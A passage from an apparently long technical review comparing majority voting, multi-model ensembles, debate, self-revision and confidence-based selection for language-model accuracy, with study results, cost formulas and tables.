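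The contrast comes largely from the format of the questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions, every model was wrong on 10 of them (12.7%). With four options, at least one model is likely to guess right. If 52 models guessed independently, the chance that all of them missed would be about one in three million.

The MATH-500 figures probably overstate how often all models fail. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6%, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on this benchmark in Loo's tests. Chen's program compared final answers, so some of the 17 shared failures may be right answers written in a form the program didn't recognise.

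The ceiling also can't be worked out from how often pairs of models fail together, and it doesn't determine how well a vote does. Suppose three models each get two out of four questions wrong, and every pair fails together on exactly one question. There are two ways this can happen:

- All three models get one question right, and a different pair fails on each of the others. The ceiling is 100%, but if the wrong models agree with each other, the vote is right on only one question.
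- All three models fail on one question, and a different single model fails on each of the others. The ceiling is 75%, and the vote reaches it.

Weak members can also make a vote less accurate than its best member alone. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on an easier mix of questions.

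Mixing models worked better when they were about equally accurate. In one test, a vote over three such models beat a vote over three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Chen also tried four programs that picked a model for each question. None achieved more than about a tenth of the possible gain, and one of them, a language model, always picked the model with the best overall score.

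### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a vote over all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option, with an average agreement of 87%.

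The majority vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help holds only in comparison with the best model. They attribute the failure to models making errors together. Shared errors did lower the vote's accuracy considerably, since 15 independent models with the same average would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The vote also gave Gemini's answers no more weight than those of two models that scored below 60%.

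Using only the best model requires first identifying it with questions whose answers are known. Here, choosing Gemini would have been fairly safe, because its lead over every other model was statistically significant.

The 98.4% is not a realistic target for a better selection rule, because with 15 models and four options, some of the correct answers that only one model gave were probably guesses. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. One that all 15 models got wrong depended on an official resolution that the prompt didn't include.

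### Do different model families prevent shared errors?

Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 open models' verdicts on whether claims were true, obtained by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

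The benefit is small because shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, r, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving r at 0.36 reduces that chance to 6.8%. Adding a more accurate model can therefore help more than adding one whose errors are less correlated.

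Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can also look for false claims that both models accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, it rated the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data. On new datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

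### Letting copies of a model debate

Debates between copies of a model usually end with a vote. Huang and colleagues found that these debates did worse than a plain vote over the same number of answers, and Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why debate might add nothing.

One analysis describes each copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The copy gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. Each time the copy reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

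Suppose every copy starts with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 6 on a wrong one, so it is right 40% of the time. Each answer it reads adds 1 to the matching weight. If it reads five answers, two will be right on average, which brings the weights to 6 and 9 and leaves the chance of a right answer at 6/15, or 40%. In a particular debate, four of the five might be right, raising the chance to 8/15, or 53%, or only one might be, lowering it to 5/15, or 33%. These changes cancel out on average, so a copy's expected accuracy stays at 40% however long the debate lasts. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

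The proof assumes that the copies a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. It also assumes that each answer counts as one piece of evidence, whatever the reasoning behind it. This excludes the main reason to hold a debate, which is that a good argument might lead models to reject a popular answer. The copies' accuracy will rise if they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and fall if they do the reverse.

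The theorem also concerns the accuracy of individual copies, not of the final vote. Debate tends to make the copies agree, and voting helps less when voters have adopted each other's answers. A vote after the debate can therefore be less accurate than one before it, even if each copy is as accurate as it was.

Choi and colleagues compared the two on seven tests, using five copies of a model that all read one another's answers. These are the average scores:

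| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, one arithmetic test accounts for the whole difference between the plain vote and two rounds of debate. The vote scored 99% on it and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the plain vote still led the debate by about 2.5 points without the arithmetic test. The debate also used 15 answers per question and the vote five, so a comparison using the same number of answers would favour the vote more.

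With three or more rounds, Qwen's arithmetic score fell to 67%, below the 81% it scored with one answer. The theorem doesn't predict a loss that large, so the copies probably abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues also tried to push debates towards the right answer. When they used the answer key to stop copies from changing right answers, Qwen's average rose to about 83% after five rounds. This method has no practical use because it needs the answer key, so they tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, reaching about 76% after two rounds, but neither beat the plain vote's 76.9%.

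When the copies have different roles, the assumption of equal beliefs no longer holds, and debate did slightly better than voting. On the medical questions, two rounds of debate among the doctor, the psychologist and the other roles scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote without debate, a difference of only five questions.

### Choosing by something other than the count

The simplest alternative to counting votes is to ask the model to pick one of its own samples, but researchers have also built more specialised methods. Marina and colleagues trained a small program to rank the candidate answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues had a language model compare solutions where they diverge. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), He, Qiao and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to overturn a two-to-one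 majority. DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), discards samples in which the model was less confident and gives the remaining votes different weights.

| Method | Signal | Gain over a plain vote | Results outside the tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by Marina and colleagues | Vote counts, answer length and meaning, consistency of reasoning | 3.6% to 8.0% in relative terms, with 99 samples | Worked between two question-answering sets, much worse on MATH-500 |
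| Auditing by Yang and colleagues | Reasoning steps just after solutions diverge | 3.2 points on average | 3.9 to 5.7 points on AMC, which supplied no training questions |
| Overturning by He and colleagues | 22 features of a debate | 1.7 points | No test on a new dataset |
| DeepConf | Probabilities of the model's tokens | Little change in a later test with 128 samples | Useful for some models, worse than chance for another |

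The ranking gains are relative, so an 8% gain on a score of 40% would be 3.2 points. The ranker can rank an answer with fewer votes first if it is close in meaning to the other candidates or if the solutions that led to it share similar steps. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the ranker with 18 samples beat a majority vote over 99. Closeness in meaning is less informative for numbers, since 58 is no better than 19 if the correct answer is 9. This may be why the gain was smallest on MATH-500.

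Yang and colleagues' method merges similar steps from different solutions into a tree. Where the tree branches, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses which branch to follow. In the pencil problem, it would compare "subtract 25" with "subtract 75" without reading both solutions in full.

The method gained 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K with the strongest model, whose votes were already right more than 92% of the time. The larger gains on AMC are encouraging, but AMC didn't test the method on an unfamiliar subject, because the training set included problems from MATH, which are also competition problems.

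The tree improved on the vote even without training, and training increased the gain. On two sets of factual questions, the untrained version scored 2.5 and 1.1 points higher than the vote, and the trained version scored 4.4 and 3.5 points higher. A model that read the complete solutions and picked one scored 0.7 points higher than the vote on the first set, which could be chance, and 1.3 points lower on the second.

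No selection rule could have fixed most of the vote's errors in these tests. Yang and colleagues used three solutions per question, and when the vote was wrong, all three were wrong in 83% of cases on one set and 76% on the other.

A study by He and colleagues examined debates between models from three companies on 1,754 questions. The models split two to one on 686 of these, and the minority was right in 175 cases, or about a quarter, so always siding with the minority would do far more harm than good. Their classifier, which uses features such as how often the models changed their answers and whether the minority introduced new arguments, overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly. GPT-4o, given the same debates, overturned 164 majorities but only 70 correctly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

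The classifier's gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose its confidence threshold separately for each of the six datasets, using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six, the gain was 1.1 points, but they chose that threshold on the same data too.

DeepConf measures confidence at each token by averaging the negative logarithms of the most likely candidates' probabilities, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) explains. Two candidates at 99% and 1% give 2.3, while two at 50% give 0.7, so a higher number means the probability is more concentrated on one token. DeepConf can average this measure over a whole solution, or over only the end or the least confident stretch.

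Althoubi found no significant gain from weighting votes by confidence, but didn't test discarding samples. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did, and reports that methods like DeepConf barely changed the vote with 128 samples per question unless they kept only the most confident 10%. That stricter filter worked less well than in DeepConf's original tests, perhaps because it left only about 13 votes, compared with 51 from the 512 samples used in those tests.

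Models can even be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested one of DeepConf's confidence measures on five reasoning models and four benchmarks. The measure rated a right sample above a wrong one for the same question between 35% and 76% of the time. For one model, Ministral 3 14B, the figure was below 50% on all four benchmarks, so giving more weight to confident samples would tend to favour wrong answers.

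Iwase and colleagues propose a different signal. They cut each solution off three quarters through, have the model write a new ending, and give more weight to answers that reappear. With gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, right answers reappeared 88% of the time and wrong ones 43%. The method needs no training, and they used the same cutting point for all models and benchmarks in their main tests. It typically matched a plain vote's best accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

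It can also change the winner. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the right one appears in a share p of the first solutions. When the two endings disagree, both answers get the same weight, so only repeated answers affect the result. If right answers reappear at a rate c and wrong ones at a rate w, the right answer wins a large vote when pc is greater than (1 − p)w, or:

p > w/(c + w)

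With rates of 88% and 43%, the right answer needs only about 33% of the first solutions instead of 50%.

But these rates are averages over many questions, and the wrong answer may be unusually stable on the questions where a vote fails. If a solution to the pencil problem is cut after the step that gives away 25 pencils, most new endings will lead to 59 again.

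## At equal cost, is it better to revise or to sample again?

A model that revises its answer writes more text than one that answers once, so a gain over a single answer doesn't show that revision was worth the extra computation. The same computation could have been used to sample several fresh answers and take a vote. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, and voting did better. The same comparison for revision requires a way to measure computation, and the choice of measure affects how many answers are sampled for the vote.

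### What revision and voting cost

Suppose a question is 100 tokens long, each solution 300 and each critique 100. The model writes a draft, then goes through three rounds of critique and rewriting, with everything written so far included in each prompt. Over seven calls, it writes four solutions and three critiques, a total of 1,500 tokens, the same as five independent solutions.

The methods differ far more in how much text the model reads. Not counting the short instructions in each prompt, the model reads 100 tokens for the draft, 400 for the first critique, 500 for the first rewrite and 1,300 for the last rewrite.

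| | Three rounds of revision | Vote over five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7 | 5 |
| Generated tokens | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Input tokens | 5,200 | 500 |
| Writing time at 50 tokens per second | 30 seconds | 6 seconds, if all run at once |

If q, s and k are the lengths of the question, a solution and a critique, then R rounds cost:

generated tokens = s + R(s + k)

input tokens = q + R(2q + 2s + k) + R(R − 1)(s + k)

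The last term grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, because each round's input includes all the earlier rounds. Going from three rounds to six raises the generated tokens from 1,500 to 2,700 but the input tokens from 5,200 to 17,500. Keeping only the latest draft and critique in the prompt avoids this growth, and six rounds then take 5,500 input tokens.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes three measures of cost: the number of calls, the total number of tokens, and the price, which usually combines a rate per input token and a rate per output token. In the example, the vote gets five samples if only generated tokens count. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the price of the revision would buy nearly eight samples. If input and output tokens cost the same, it would buy nearly 17. Discounts for re-reading stored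 text would lower these last two numbers.

Revision is also slower because each call has to wait for the one before. Parallel samples don't have to wait, but they slow each other down because they share the hardware. On the machine that Mirzaei used, which had no graphics processor, handling 32 requests at once raised total output about fivefold, from about 58 tokens per second to about 300, while each request ran at roughly a sixth of its normal speed.

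### Thirty-six comparisons with a vote

Wang and colleagues allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. That was enough for a vote over 20 answers, a three-round debate between six copies of a model, or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections. Voting beat debate and Reflexion on most of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA. Using more calls or tokens for debate or Reflexion sometimes lowered accuracy. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model rates partial solutions and continues the promising ones, beat voting by a wide margin on the Game of 24 with GPT-4 and an equal budget. With GPT-3.5, it did worse than voting.

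Those results came from 100 questions per dataset and had no margins of error, so Mirzaei repeated the comparison with statistical tests. He used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Seven methods were tested on the two smaller models and four on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons across the two datasets. No method had access to the right answer.

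Mirzaei compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens. For example, Self-Refine on the largest model averaged 1,374 tokens per GSM8K question, and one sampled solution averaged 285, so the matching vote used about 4.8 samples. Mirzaei estimated the accuracy of that vote by interpolating between votes over four and six samples.

No method was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was significantly worse. In all ten, a model rewrote its own answer or chose among its own samples. Mirzaei corrected for the number of methods tested on each model and benchmark. With a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons at once, only the two largest losses remain significant. But Self-Refine, best-of-eight and a version of Reflexion that always retries scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

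These are the results for Self-Refine with three rounds:

| Model size and test | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote with the same generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
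| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as one greedy answer while using about five to six times as many tokens. The model probably kept most of its answers, though fixes and new errors could also have cancelled out. Self-Refine therefore lost to majority voting mostly because voting improved accuracy with the same number of tokens. The version of Reflexion that always retries did worse, and on the largest model it scored below one greedy answer on both tests, at 87.3% and 63.3%.

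### Judging and counting the same samples

Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing an answer from the same eight samples. In one, the model read all eight solutions and picked the best. In the other, a program picked the most common answer.

| Model size and test | Model picks | Program counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
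| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

This is the study's cleanest evidence, because only the final choice differs. On MATH-500, the middle model's picks were less accurate than a typical single sample, which was right 55.7% of the time. The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time.

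The gap almost disappears at 7 billion parameters, but the model still wasn't better than a majority vote at choosing the right answer. It disagreed with the majority on only 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions and 24 of the MATH-500 ones. In the disagreements where one of them was right, it was the model 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. To beat the vote, the model would have to be right in more than half of these cases. Mirzaei notes that training may achieve this, since in earlier work a model of about this size beat a vote after being trained to judge its own answers.

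Counting input tokens makes picking look even worse, because the model has to re-read all eight solutions. For the middle model on MATH-500, picking then trails a vote of equal cost by 16.8 points instead of 14.1.

### A retry loop that never ran

Reflexion tries again only if the model judges its answer wrong. In Mirzaei's tests, the smallest model approved every answer it gave, including 39 on GSM8K and 81 on MATH-500 that counted as wrong (a false acceptance rate of 100%), so the method never made a second attempt. Its results still looked good, at 74.0% on GSM8K using only 323 tokens, because it generated just one answer and a short approval.

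The middle model used the same prompts but retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. On MATH-500, retrying raised its average to 2,592 tokens per question and its accuracy to 62.0%, from 61.3% for one greedy answer. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether such a loop ran, so Mirzaei recommends reporting how often it runs.

### How far these results reach

With 150 questions, Mirzaei could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, so revision could still help slightly. The models are also small and old by late-2026 standards, and each method had only one set of prompts.

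On MATH-500, a limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some long solutions. This hurts a method with one final answer more than a vote, where other samples may finish. On the 109 questions that the largest model finished under every method, best-of-eight beat the equal-cost vote by 2.7 points, and Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points. But dropping the unfinished questions also removes many of the hard ones, so neither analysis is clearly right.

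The comparison also requires answers that a program can count. For an essay or a summary, the alternative to revision might be picking one draft at random, which revision could easily beat.

### A cheap second call

A review can use far fewer tokens than another solution. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model answer 500 GSM8K questions and check each answer in a second call. The check fixed five answers and broke one, raising accuracy from 85.4% to 86.2%. It added an average of 39 tokens to the 376 in the first call, because the model usually just confirmed its answer.

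With so few changes, the gain could be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the 11.2 points the paper reports over direct prompting, which scored 75.0%, because the first call used a different prompt and had already reached 85.4%. The paper didn't compare revision with a vote, but a vote wouldn't have fit so small a budget. Two samples with random tie-breaking are no better than one, so a useful vote needs at least three, which here would add about 750 tokens.

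On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%, because the second call fixed four programs and broke 51. It also nearly tripled the number of generated tokens. A revised version used a "confidence gate" to decide whether to make the second call, and accuracy stayed at 95.1%. The gate checked whether the first response contained a complete block of code, rather than measuring confidence in the program, and so skipped the second call on 163 of the 164 tasks.

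The damage came mainly from an instruction in the second prompt to always write out the final function, which led the model to rewrite programs that already worked. The gate prevented a large loss with that prompt, but it was unnecessary once Prajapati and Mohite removed the instruction. Without the gate, the second call then fixed two programs and broke none, for an accuracy of 96.3%.

### Do reasoning models make better use of revision?

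*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with independent sampling on AIME 2025 and a set of 167 programming problems. The models were Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with up to eight solutions in a revision chain. A program chose among the independent solutions by majority vote in mathematics and by the number of tests passed in programming. Independent sampling generally did better than revision. On the mathematics problems, the revision prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems with its answer.

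Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that independent samples benefit from the final vote or selection, but applying the same step to a revision chain didn't close the gap. The second was that longer prompts make the model worse. But when they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%.

The third explanation, that a model seeing its old answers explores less, fits much better. Solutions in a revision chain were more alike than independent ones, and the model spent fewer tokens thinking about each new solution. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth solutions, with nearly the same reasoning. When the researchers supplied error messages from every test, including the hidden ones used for grading, revision caught up with independent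 sampling for two of the three models. Users wouldn't normally have this form of oracle feedback, so the result only shows what good feedback could do.

This comparison matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. Revision used fewer generated tokens than independent sampling because the models produced less reasoning in later rounds. More rounds of revision might not have helped, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's programming accuracy stayed flat as it revised with the full history in its prompt.

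Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, either independently or with each attempt building on the last. They took a vote over the answers in both cases, so the revision method combined revising with voting. It beat independent sampling in 43 of 45 comparisons, by as much as 46.7 points.

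The token limit was the same for both methods, but it probably favoured revision. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the reasoning models in Park and colleagues' tests averaged 5,575 for a correct solution to a competition problem. An independent attempt that reaches the limit may have no answer, while a revision chain can continue from where it stopped. The scores fit this explanation. A vote over nine attempts by gpt-oss-20b scored 43.3% on AIME 2025, while in Komiyama and colleagues' tests a single answer from the same model scored 76.3%. Revision led by an average of about 19 points on the AIME problems but only 4.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where solutions are probably shorter.

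In a separate test, Sharma and Chopra made both methods use their full budgets on GPQA-Diamond. Revision scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher with budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Splitting such small budgets between independent attempts still leaves few tokens for each, so the result is most relevant when a single solution would use much of the budget.

### Would a smaller vote have done as well?

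CoRefine, the method in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), is a stronger case for revision because it adjusts how much the model revises. A small trained program uses the model's token probabilities over a whole solution to determine whether to accept the answer, have the model recheck its reasoning, or have it try another approach. New prompts contain only short summaries of earlier attempts. The model makes about 2.7 attempts per problem on average.

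The paper's main comparison is between CoRefine and a vote over 512 samples. For DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-32B, CoRefine was more accurate on six of eight tests, while using 62 to 286 times fewer tokens. For a third model, PaCoRe-8B, it was more accurate on one test and less accurate on three.

A 512-sample vote is a poor baseline, though, because most of its samples add little. The table shows results for DeepSeek-8B on four competitions. The last column estimates how many samples could have been generated with the tokens CoRefine used, based on the average number of tokens per sample in the 20-sample vote.

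| Competition | One answer | Vote over 512 | Vote over 20 | CoRefine | Samples for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 4.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.4% | 82.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 4.5 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 4.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.0% | 69.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 8.4 |

The 20-sample vote also beat the 512-sample vote on three of these tests, so beating the larger vote isn't much evidence for revision. Across all three models, CoRefine was more accurate than the 20-sample vote on five tests, equal on two and less accurate on five. Its average accuracy was only 0.2 points higher, but it used 32% to 95% fewer tokens.

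A vote over four or five samples would have been the fairest comparison for most of the DeepSeek tests, but Jin and colleagues don't report one. If a vote that size achieved two thirds of the 20-sample vote's gain, it would score about 88% on both AIME 2024 and BRUMO. CoRefine scored about two points higher than that on AIME 2024 and one point lower on BRUMO. Each competition has only 30 problems, so both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth.

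On HMMT, CoRefine beat both votes by a wide margin, which is harder to dismiss. But DeepConf, which uses the same kind of confidence signal to filter and weight votes, reached 82.0% with 20 samples. Much of CoRefine's gain on HMMT may therefore come from the confidence signal, although CoRefine needed only about half as many tokens.

Another reason for caution is that the controller was trained on labelled solutions from the same four competitions. Jin and colleagues say they trained on 30% of the problems and kept the rest for testing, but some of their results cover all 30 problems in each competition. Using fewer tokens also didn't always save time. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, CoRefine used 95% fewer tokens than the 20-sample vote but took 38% longer.

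CoRefine Tree, which combines sampling and revision, did best. It starts with several independent samples and revises only the ones its controller doesn't accept. It matched or beat the 20-sample vote on 11 of 12 tests, using 43% to 91% fewer tokens. Starting with independent samples also protects it against the narrowing that Gu and colleagues observed.

### Stopping when the answers agree

Some of CoRefine's savings come from stopping early on easy problems, but majority voting can also stop early. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time and stops once there is a more than 95% chance, based on the counts of the two leading answers, that the leader is the more likely of the two.

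If the first k answers all match, the chance is 1 − (1/2)^(k + 1). Three matching answers give 93.75% and four give 96.9%, so the program stops after four. If one of the first four disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes to one before the program stops. On 17 datasets with three older models, the method needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed vote, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The method takes longer, because it waits for each answer before deciding whether to draw another and so can't run all its samples at once. Drawing them in small batches is a compromise.

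The rule estimates which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. If the model gives 59 for the pencil problem 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that the first four samples are all 59, which ends the vote. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, since 59 would win a larger vote too. Stopping early causes a new error only when a wrong answer takes an early lead but the right answer would have won the full vote. If 60% of samples give the right answer, 9, and the rest give 59, the chance that the first four are all 59 is about 2.6%.

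Unanimous errors can be common on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on three medical benchmarks, all samples agreed on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13% to 22% of those answers were wrong. On a harder benchmark, they all agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong. A second model may not catch such errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 GPQA questions wrong. Relying on a stable answer within one response is also risky. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), Mo, Zhao and Geng stopped models once their provisional answers stayed the same, and one stop in nine kept an answer that the model would later have abandoned.

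Asking the model to reconsider doesn't solve the problem either. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Adding retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A change is therefore a useful sign that the original answer may be wrong, but accepting every change automatically could still do harm. With 134 wrong answers in 1,000, a model that changed 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones would abandon about 27 wrong answers and 35 right ones.

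Adaptive sampling also creates a billing problem when the provider decides how many samples to draw. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows how a dishonest provider could add samples that look necessary. Suppose the first four samples all answer 9, which should end the vote. The provider draws a fifth, gets 59, and reports it as the fourth. The reported sequence is now 9, 9, 9, 59, 9, which doesn't meet the stopping rule, so the customer pays for at least seven samples instead of four. Every sample is genuine, and the provider can add few enough extra samples to stay below an auditor's threshold for suspicion.

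### Do the results apply to the newest models?

None of these experiments tests a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from NVIDIA's preparation for that year's IMO, where revising proofs seemed to help more than making the same number of new attempts. But those revisions relied on feedback from trained reviewers, and majority voting wasn't possible because proofs have no short final answer to count.

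The older benchmarks wouldn't settle the question for current models. A model that gets 98% of questions right makes three mistakes in 150, so even a method that fixed them all would gain only two points, well below what Mirzaei's experiment could detect. A useful test would need harder questions and a count of all the input and output tokens each method uses.
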